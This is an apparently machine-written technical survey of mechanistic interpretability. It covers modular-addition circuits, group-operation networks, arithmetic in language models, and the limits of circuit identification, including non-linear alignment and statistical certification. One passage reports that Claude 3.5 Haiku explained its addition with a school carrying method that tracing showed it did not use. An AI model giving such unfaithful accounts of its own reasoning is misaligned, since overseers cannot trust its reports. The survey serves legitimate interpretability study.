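$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

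The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 1 and 3 but zero for 5 and 11, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 6 and 12 is also the centre, so a pizza with a single circle can't distinguish 5 + 11 from 6 + 12. When the modulus is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.03 for the pairs that come closest.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart:

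| Test | Fixed attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry measures whether a small change to the first number's embedding affects a logit in the same way as an identical change to the second number's. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts.

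The gradient test is weaker evidence for the pizza than its score suggests. With fixed attention, the ReLU layer receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients with respect to each embedding should be nearly equal regardless of what the network computes afterward. Zhong and colleagues use the test mainly to rule out the clock, and treat distance irrelevance as the better sign of a pizza. In their most convincing experiment, they keep only one circle at a time. The fixed-attention network then fails completely when the two inputs differ by particular amounts, and the pizza formula explains 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

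"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports results for networks that mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention grew, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But these results cover only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which was 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Many of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has a detailed explanation of how those networks work.

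### How the pizza's ReLU layer works

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the step that the earlier work had only measured. In a fixed-attention network, nearly every ReLU unit responds to one frequency and has its own phase φ, the angle at which it responds most. Its output weights have a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units approximates the area under a curve by rectangles, one per unit:

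$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

Here k includes the factor 2π/59, and the right-hand side is the term the network needs. In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5%. Using a method that avoids checking every input, they could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the error, depending on the frequency. They trained 150 more networks, and in 100 of the 151, all the units' input and output frequencies matched.

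They then found something awkward. The clock formula fitted the full logits of this "pizza" network better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The reason lies in a weaker second frequency in each unit, usually double the main one, which adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

When a and b are nearly opposite, the pizza factor is close to zero but −cos(k(a − b)) is close to 1, so the second frequency supplies a signal where the main one fails. Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the logits from the absolute-value part alone fitted the pizza formula with an R² of 0.99. Someone who fitted formulas only to the final logits would have classified this network as a clock.

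Zhong and colleagues had seen the same pairing of frequencies in their own network's embeddings and called the extra circles "accompanying pizzas". They thought of them as contributing little to the final predictions, though accuracy reached 100% only when these circles were included.

### Does one algorithm cover both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of the same, more abstract procedure. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number in both lists.

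A coset is a set of numbers that share a remainder. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers where a wave of a given frequency has similar values. For example, in the table for 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only the right answer, 2, is in all three sets.

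The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ whenever the number of frequencies m satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where n is the modulus. For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough half the time and six are enough 90% of the time. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. In clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

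They tested the idea in networks with up to four layers. In the first layer, the input to nearly every ReLU unit was a wave in a plus a wave in b, at the same frequency. Replacing units with fitted waves generally left accuracy intact, although deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. With modulus 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce them. But many learned only one such frequency alongside several that do not, so the authors settled on an approximate version of the theorem.

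*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, challenges the clock more directly. The team downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at all the ReLU units of one frequency together. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to those units would form a ring, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point. In both networks they formed a filled disc instead, as the pizza predicts. The "clock" network's units also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to identify a pizza. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. A different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), appeared only when the network received the two embeddings side by side instead of added or averaged.

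| Description | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The sine and cosine of the summed angle, which the output weights read | How the ReLU layer helps produce them |
| Pizza | The averaged embeddings and the errors on nearly opposite numbers | The correction from the doubled frequency |
| Numerical integration | How ReLU units double an angle | Networks with learned attention |
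| Approximate remainders | Why a handful of frequencies is enough, across several designs | Which pairs of numbers are hardest |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the explanations describe different stages of the network's computation. Nanda and colleagues' result about what the output weights use is compatible with a disc earlier in the network. Their account does conflict with the disc if one says, as Zhong and colleagues do, that attention performs the whole multiplication before the ReLU layer. The disc is strong evidence against the clock on that point, because it was found in the same network that served as the example of a clock. But the two networks behaved differently in Zhong and colleagues' tests, and calling both of them pizzas doesn't explain why one scored 0.85 for distance irrelevance and the other 0.17. A correction like the one Yip and colleagues found could make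 a pizza's logits less dependent on the difference between the numbers, but these studies didn't test whether it does so in this network.

The remainder account is probably right, but it covers more networks because it is less specific. It would fit both a network that fails on 5 + 11 and one that doesn't. The pizza formula is more useful for predicting the effect of removing a circle.

The trigonometric pattern also appears in a network that works with images rather than tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures turns them into periodic features and combines these using the same identities.

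### Networks that combine rearrangements

A similar dispute concerns networks trained on other finite groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Modular addition is one example, and S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five cards, is another. A network trained on S₅ receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement z that has the same effect as y followed by x.

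*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the trigonometric account to groups using representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. In this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for x, y and the inverse of z combined. For rearrangements of three cards, the matrices can be the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The trace is 2 if nothing moves, −1 for a rotation and 0 for a reflection, so the right answer scores 2 and the other five candidates score less. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), as in the trigonometric mechanism.

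*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2024) studied the same networks and reached a different conclusion. For example, one unit might test whether card 1 ends up in place 4. One of its inputs depends only on where y puts card 1, and the other only on which place x moves into place 4. If those places match, the inputs cancel and the unit is inactive. Otherwise, the unit can become active and favour outputs that put card 1 somewhere else. Many rearrangements give the unit the same input. For instance, 24 of the 120 choices of y put card 1 in place 3, so they all give the same input, and those 24 form a coset.

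Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both accounts describe individual units correctly but don't explain how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the ReLU units multiply. The coset account describes when a unit's inputs cancel, but a ReLU unit is also inactive whenever its total input is negative, so inactivity alone doesn't show that the places match.

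Wu and colleagues' own account fills this gap. For rearrangements, their formula amounts to giving each place i a number $v_i$ and scoring a candidate z by

$$\text{constant} - \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{x^{-1}(z(j))} - v_{y(j)}\big),$$

where j runs over the cards. The first index is the place from which x would have to take card j to put it where z does, and the second is the place where y actually left it.

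Suppose there are three cards, A, B and C, and the numbers for places 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 4. Let y put A in place 2, B in place 3 and C in place 1, and let x swap places 2 and 3. The right answer has A in place 3, B in place 2 and C in place 1, and all three of its differences are zero. A wrong candidate with A in place 1, B in place 2 and C in place 3 has differences of 1 − 2 = −1 for A, 4 − 4 = 0 for B and 2 − 1 = 1 for C, so it loses 1 point. The ReLU sets the negative difference to zero, but every wrong candidate still loses points, because the differences always add up to zero and so at least one of them must be positive.

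To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of a minimum accuracy (a later section explains how such proofs work). They trained 100 networks on S₅, all of which were fully accurate:

| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

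The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks actually departed from the account, for example by lacking some of the units it requires. Among the 55 networks without a visible departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

The coset account's score of 0% does not refute it, because the proof had to assume the worst about everything the account leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. All 100 networks had both the coset pattern and the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues described. The test does show that the coset pattern, as Wu and colleagues formalised it, constrains a network too little to guarantee any accuracy. They did not report a separate score for the representation account.

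Interventions had not exposed this weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support their account, but on a network for which that account could not hold. The results again seemed to support it.

Wu and colleagues' account also explains a puzzle from the earlier work, where networks learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations far more often than the other. By their count, a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the common representation and 100 for the other.

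### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition and many other skills from ordinary text, and they have too many possible inputs to list. Three studies have described how these models add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that several mid-sized models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as a helix. The helix combines a straight direction that tracks size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm, which turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b.

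In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced arithmetic in models such as Llama-3-8B to a "bag of heuristics", a small set of units that each follow a simple rule. One unit might raise the logits of certain answers when the first number lies in some range, and another might do so when the result has a particular remainder when divided by some number. No single unit computes the sum, but together they usually give the right answer the highest logit.

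Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The paper used a method like the one Goodfire tried on GPT-2. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Researchers found no such procedure when they traced the model's computation. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add separately. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, even though the method it described correctly gives 95.

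Sun and colleagues, whose probes for three-digit sums were described earlier, provide some indirect support for circles. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe that read the first digit of the sum as an angle did as well in the last layers as a much larger probe, while one that read it as a position on a straight line did badly. Similar probes also worked when the model solved word problems step by step, and asking the model to redo the steps they flagged corrected up to 11% of its mistakes. These results show that the digit has a circular code near the output, but they don't show which procedure produced it.

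The three accounts may overlap. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 responds once every 10 numbers, so it could be using one of the helix's circles as input. A unit that responds to sums between 88 and 97 could be using the helix's straight direction. Combining a range with a final digit also resembles the remainder account, since each rule leaves a set of candidates and only one number satisfies both. Testing for this overlap would require removing a single circle from the helix in one model and checking whether the units whose rules depend on that circle's period stop working. The studies also used different models, so the accounts may differ partly because the models add differently.

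### When a collection of heuristics is an algorithm

The pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the definition of an algorithmic hypothesis because they have two named intermediate results and a rule for combining them. This hypothesis predicts that changing the final digit from 5 to 7 should make the answer 97, and that lowering the estimate from 92 to 62 should make it 65. If the estimate is off by more than about 5, the answer should be wrong by exactly 10. Forgetting to carry the 1 in the method taught at school causes the same error, so telling the two procedures apart would require changing the estimate directly.

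A bag of heuristics is harder to judge. If each unit covers its own irregular set of sums, a full description could be as long as a table of the answers, and calling it an algorithm would add nothing. For two whole numbers below 100, that table has 10,000 entries, so a useful description must be much shorter. The description should also be fixed before testing and then predict the model's answers on new pairs, including its mistakes.

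The most informative measurement might be how fast the description of a network grows with the range of its inputs. A lookup table for modular addition grows with the square of the modulus, while the number of frequencies in McCracken and colleagues' networks grew only with its logarithm. One could similarly count the heuristics a language model needs for two-digit sums, then for three-digit and four-digit sums. If ten times the range requires only a few more heuristics, they are probably parts of one procedure. If the number of heuristics grows almost as fast as the number of sums, the model is closer to a lookup table.

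Sun and Toneva's method compares the procedures two networks use without first writing those procedures down. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, then checks whether the internal states of one network's variants differ from those of the other's. They tried it on language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, GPT-2 models averaged 0.73 with one another, Pythia models averaged 0.92, and models from different families averaged 0.13. Earlier studies had likewise found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia.

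For addition, one could build separate transformers that carry digits, add angles, or combine an estimate of the sum with its final digit, and then test which one a language model most resembles. This requires knowing in advance which components matter, and Sun and Toneva stress that the result depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, could count as the same in a coarse description but would not in a finer one.

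## Why a passed test may not single out one algorithm

The clock and the pizza each had good evidence behind them, and so did the rival accounts of networks that combine rearrangements. Several results suggest that this problem is general and that a stricter test would not fix it, although each result depends on assumptions that a particular claim may not meet.

Suppose two mechanisms produce the same data in every experiment a researcher can run, and a claim is true of one and false of the other. Any rule for accepting the claim will accept it equally often in both cases. A rule that accepts the claim at most 5% of the time when it is false will therefore accept it at most 5% of the time when it is true, however much data there is. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind MINAR) applies this argument to networks of noisy on-off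 units. It proves that for any recurrent network and any delay, some network without loops gives the same outputs after that delay. Tests of inputs and outputs at that delay can therefore never establish that a network has loops. In one of the paper's examples, however, recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

So a claim about mechanism needs evidence from inside the network. The harder question is whether the usual internal tests leave only one explanation.

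### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether a passed test singles out one algorithm in networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

A first search found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. On average, each circuit's units could be labelled as logic gates in 535.8 ways, or about 45,500 in all, such that each unit's label follows from the labels one layer earlier. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different alignments in total.

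A hand-built network shows how this can happen. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and the network answers "true" if the following sum is above ¼:

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)\big].$$

The first bracket computes "x without y, or y without x", and the second computes "x or y, but not both". Each bracket equals 1 when XOR is true and 0 otherwise, so either one gives the right answer without the other. Two circuits with different algorithms therefore pass the test, and both are in the network, so it would be a mistake to report one of them as the whole mechanism.

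A second ambiguity comes from how we label a unit's values. The unit ReLU(x + y) holds 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "true", it is an "or" gate, and if we count only 2, it is an "and" gate. In this circuit, the unit beside it rules out the second labelling, because that unit is also an "and" gate and two copies of "and" are not enough to compute XOR. In the trained networks, however, many labellings passed this kind of check.

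The totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and two circuits may differ by a single connection. But the ambiguity grew with network size. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate, with no further reduction beyond about four gates.

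### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so the evidence for these models comes from proofs and partial searches. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible sets of connections grows so quickly with a network's size that some very different sets must produce nearly the same final activations. If the right answer's score exceeds the others by more than the remaining difference can change, these sets give the same prediction. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that the network normally uses any particular one.

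*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) searched for alternative circuits in pre-trained models from three families by testing every subset of the neurons that an ordinary circuit analysis would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The proof about leads might suggest the reverse, since a large lead leaves room for more circuits, but perhaps many different small changes can tip an unsure model's answer. The paper also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

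Some of the variety in circuits comes from the method used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an output component that works only if two earlier components both do. Corrupting any of the three breaks the answer, so a test that corrupts one component at a time finds them all. A test that corrupts everything and then restores one component at a time finds only the output component, because restoring one earlier component leaves the other broken. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different reasonable analyses were not interchangeable.

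### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations as the map from activations to an algorithm's variables, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task can then pass every interchange intervention on any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

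1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
2. The activations in every layer still identify the input.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gets every answer right.

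For example, suppose a network outputs the larger of two positive whole numbers. A contrived algorithm for this task records whether the first number is even, then outputs the larger number if the record is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The record is always correct on ordinary inputs, so the algorithm solves the task. But if we copy the record "even" from a run on (8, 1) into a run on (5, 3), the algorithm outputs 0 because 5 is odd.

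To make the network appear to do the same, we first recode its activations so that each new coordinate identifies the whole input by itself. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. We then assign one coordinate to the record of whether the first number is even, which that coordinate determines because it identifies the input.

Copying this coordinate from (8, 1) into the run on (5, 3) creates a combination that no input produces. The recoding does not yet link this combination to any activations, so we can link it to unused activations from which the network outputs 0. After we do the same for every other possible swap, the network matches the algorithm every time, even though it never checks whether a number is even. The recoding contains the algorithm, and the network only turns the activations we chose into an output.

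Sutter and colleagues then showed that training can find maps that do something similar. They tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with whichever of two names it hasn't repeated. The proposed variable was the order in which the names appear. With flexible non-linear maps, models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, although they could not do the task. On the equality task described earlier, non-linear maps worked equally well in the first three layers. Rotations had worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which had seemed to show where the network held its variables.

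The map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. On the equality task, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, which the researchers attribute to the maps' limited capacity. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

Researchers usually respond by restricting the maps, most often to rotations. In the largest Pythia model tested, a rotation's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes the rotation look more trustworthy, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. A rotation is the right choice if the network stores the variable along straight directions, but whether it does is part of what researchers want to find out.

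### Patching a pathway that is normally inactive

Even a single straight direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x using three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first unit also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs. Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the component of its hidden activations along the direction halfway between the first two units with the component from a run on 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the third unit's activation. The patch uses the difference in the first unit between the two runs to activate the second.

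They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, which had the same task of completing a sentence with a name. Earlier work had found no important role for the ReLU-like units in layer 8. These 3,072 units feed only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of their activation space have no effect. Distributed alignment search still found a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names. The table compares it with a direction in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs. The first column of figures shows the average share of the right name's lead that each patch removed, so 100% means a tie. The second shows how often the patch made the model switch to the wrong name, as intended.

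| What the patch replaced | Lead removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the units in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all the units slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing just one direction among them cut its lead by nearly half. Removing the part of that direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the drop. The residual-stream direction passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues add that this effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing weights in a layer that doesn't store it.

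Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the check to the third unit in the toy network, the one that carries the input. Removing the disconnected part of its direction reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the correct unit would fail the check too.

The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Without rescaling, what remains of the misleading direction gives 2.6, which looks better than the right one. If we rescale both to length 1, both give 5. Either way, we can't use the check to tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because a change of coordinates makes the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, such a change would have to mix activations from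 different parts of the model, so the distinction means more there.

Wu and colleagues also object that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, compared with the interchange accuracy of around 85% in some of their own work. This is a good reason not to accept the direction as the location of the variable. But Makelov and colleagues point out that several components may share a function, so one that removes half the lead could matter without switching many answers by itself. Measuring only the size of the lead would have misled a researcher. Replacing the whole layer as well as the single direction takes little extra work, and in this case the result clearly indicated a problem.

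### What a finite number of experiments can certify

These arguments concern which explanations could pass a test in principle. He and colleagues ask what a researcher can establish from a limited number of interventions. They call a claim certified when a rule accepts it that would accept a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism. Their central quantity is the information distance from the network to the nearest mechanism for which the claim is false:

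$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\,\inf_{\theta'}\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

Here θ is the network's mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each a is a possible experiment, $w_a$ is the share of trials given to it, and $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of its results under θ. The KL term measures how strongly, on average, a result favours θ over θ′. The formula takes the θ′ that is hardest to rule out and the division of trials that best rules it out.

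If D* is zero, nobody can certify the claim, for the same reason that no test of outputs can distinguish two mechanisms with the same outputs. If D* is positive, certifying it takes at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average.

For example, suppose the claim is that copying two particular units from a donor input produces the predicted output more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is p, the nearest mechanism that falsifies the claim has a rate of 90%, so

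$$D^* = p\ln\frac{p}{0.9} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.1}.$$

With α = 5%, the minimum costs are as follows:

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,200 |
| 90% | 0 | Impossible |

When a result is close to a threshold, the number of test examples needed to support the claim grows as the inverse square of the gap between them. Halving the gap from two percentage points to one therefore requires about four times as many examples.

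He and colleagues used this theory to measure circuit size, which they define as the smallest number of components whose replacement produces the donor's answer more often than a given threshold. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 were 100% accurate. With a threshold of 90%, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

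GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to name the right person, while each of five other models with the same design needed two. But in each of those five models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed. A strict enough criterion can therefore single out one set of components, even in a language model. The set still depends on the threshold. With a 95% threshold, one model's circuit grew from two heads to three and then returned to two during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy stayed above 97%.

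They then tested seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion weights, on three tasks. Before each test, they registered a claim of the form "at most this many heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions it would take to certify. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. For 89% of those claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. Ruling out every smaller set takes many more interventions. It took about a thousand to rule out all the single heads in a model, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out all the pairs.

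The usual practice of estimating a success rate and comparing it with the threshold is less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still supported it 16% of the time.

All these claims concern which components carry a variable, not which algorithm uses it. For example, the base and donor sentences in the name task differ only in which name they repeat. The certified heads might carry the answer "Mary", or the instruction to copy the first name. Both would produce the donor's answer, so even a perfect score would be consistent with either. A donor sentence with the names in the opposite order could distinguish them, because copying the heads would then produce different answers depending on whether they carry the name or its position.

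Certifying a named algorithm in the same way would require stating it as a measurable claim and specifying which mechanisms would make that claim false. "Some alignment exists" is a poor choice of claim, because with unrestricted maps it is true of almost every network that solves the task.

### How far the remedies help

Restricting the maps is necessary but not sufficient. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one of its examples, a subject's grammatical gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. More flexible maps make this kind of imitation more likely. A failed search with a simple map is also inconclusive, because the network may encode the variable in a more complicated way.

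*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) identifies which changes of representation keep a valid alignment valid. This helps separate harmless changes of coordinates from real disagreements, but it assumes the first alignment was right. The best safeguard may be to choose the type of map in advance, then report how well it performs on names or numbers absent from its training data and on a network with random weights. If the map scores as well on the random network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence about what training produced.

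Preferring simpler explanations rules out some candidates, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one remained. They ask whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a quite different explanation. Which explanation is simplest also depends on the measure used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it. For example, the 10,000-entry table of sums mentioned earlier is a single object with a long description, but a one-line program can generate it.

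Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recommend explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. This counts against an explanation with a special exception for each awkward result. Several unrelated explanations could still meet the standard, because it compares each one only with slightly edited versions of itself. Their criterion of fruitfulness, or success on data that was unavailable when someone devised the explanation, seems more useful for choosing between rivals. The pizza account did well on fruitfulness when it predicted which pairs of numbers a network with one circle would get wrong.

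Training several networks from different random starts is most useful for testing claims about what a training method usually produces. The 30 parity networks, for example, show that a circuit size found in one network may not hold for others trained in the same way. But agreement across networks doesn't prove that an explanation is right for any of them, because a flexible map could yield the same spurious variable in every one.

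The last remedy is Sun and Toneva's test of whether two networks share an interpretation. In each round, they take one altered variant of each network and check whether its internal states are closer to those of its own original than the other network's states are. If the networks work in the same way, this should be true about half the time. With s such results in n rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

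$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 0.9 if the variant is closer to its own original in 11 of them, and 0.1 if it is closer in 19.

The test doesn't require guessing an algorithm, but it still has two of the earlier problems. The variants depend on a list of parts that don't matter to the task, and the circuit analysis that produced this list may have had other defensible results. The test also uses linear maps, so two networks that hold the same variable in differently curved forms could look unrelated. Even a high score shows only that two networks are alike and doesn't identify the algorithm they share.

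## Proving that the mechanism accounts for the accuracy

A compact proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas most of the tests described so far cover only the inputs and interventions that researchers tried. Gross and colleagues developed the method on the Max-of-K task.

The experiment used 151 transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head, no ReLU units and 32 activations per token. Training used 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the possible ones. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all possible lists right.

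### How the network finds the maximum

The mechanism resembles one step of the sorting transformer's procedure, except that the head attends most to the largest number. In the QK table, the score rises by about 1.236 for each unit increase in the attended number, so after softmax each extra unit multiplies a number's attention by e^1.236, or about 3.44. The score barely depends on the last number in the list, where the network gives its answer. The OV table usually has its largest entries on the diagonal, so the head copies what it attends to.

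If the other three numbers are all g below the maximum, the maximum's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{1.236g}}{e^{1.236g}+3}.$$

On [50, 49, 49, 49], the share is 3.44/6.44, or 53%. On [50, 47, 47, 47], the exponential is about 40.8 and the share is 93%.

A diagonal entry in the OV table is, on average, 21.7 higher than the other entries in its row. This puts the logit for 50 only (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7, or about 1.5, above the logit for 49 on the first list, but about 18.7 above the logit for 47 on the second. A gap of 1.5 is small enough for minor parts of the network to matter, such as the direct path from the last token to the logits, which has entries of about 2.5. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this affects the answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

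Gross and colleagues found the pattern in the QK table with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of simpler ones in order of strength. Each simple table is "rank one", meaning that every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. In the network they examined most closely, the first has a strength of 7,440 and the second less than 15, so to a good approximation

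$$W_{QK}[q,k] \approx 7440\,u_q s_k.$$

The row numbers $u_q$ are nearly constant, and the column numbers $s_k$ rise steadily with k. Gross and colleagues call the pattern in $s_k$ the size direction. It gives each number a single value that the head uses in every comparison, and they read it from the weights without training a probe. As with the sorting transformer, this evidence doesn't distinguish size from rank.

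### From weights to a guarantee

Each proof combines a calculation with a general argument. The calculation takes a network's weights and produces a lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the argument shows that the bound is valid for any network with the same design. The computation a proof needs is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. If the proof leaves part of the network unexplained, it must assume that this part behaves in the way that hurts accuracy most, whereas an ordinary ablation would use an average or random value.

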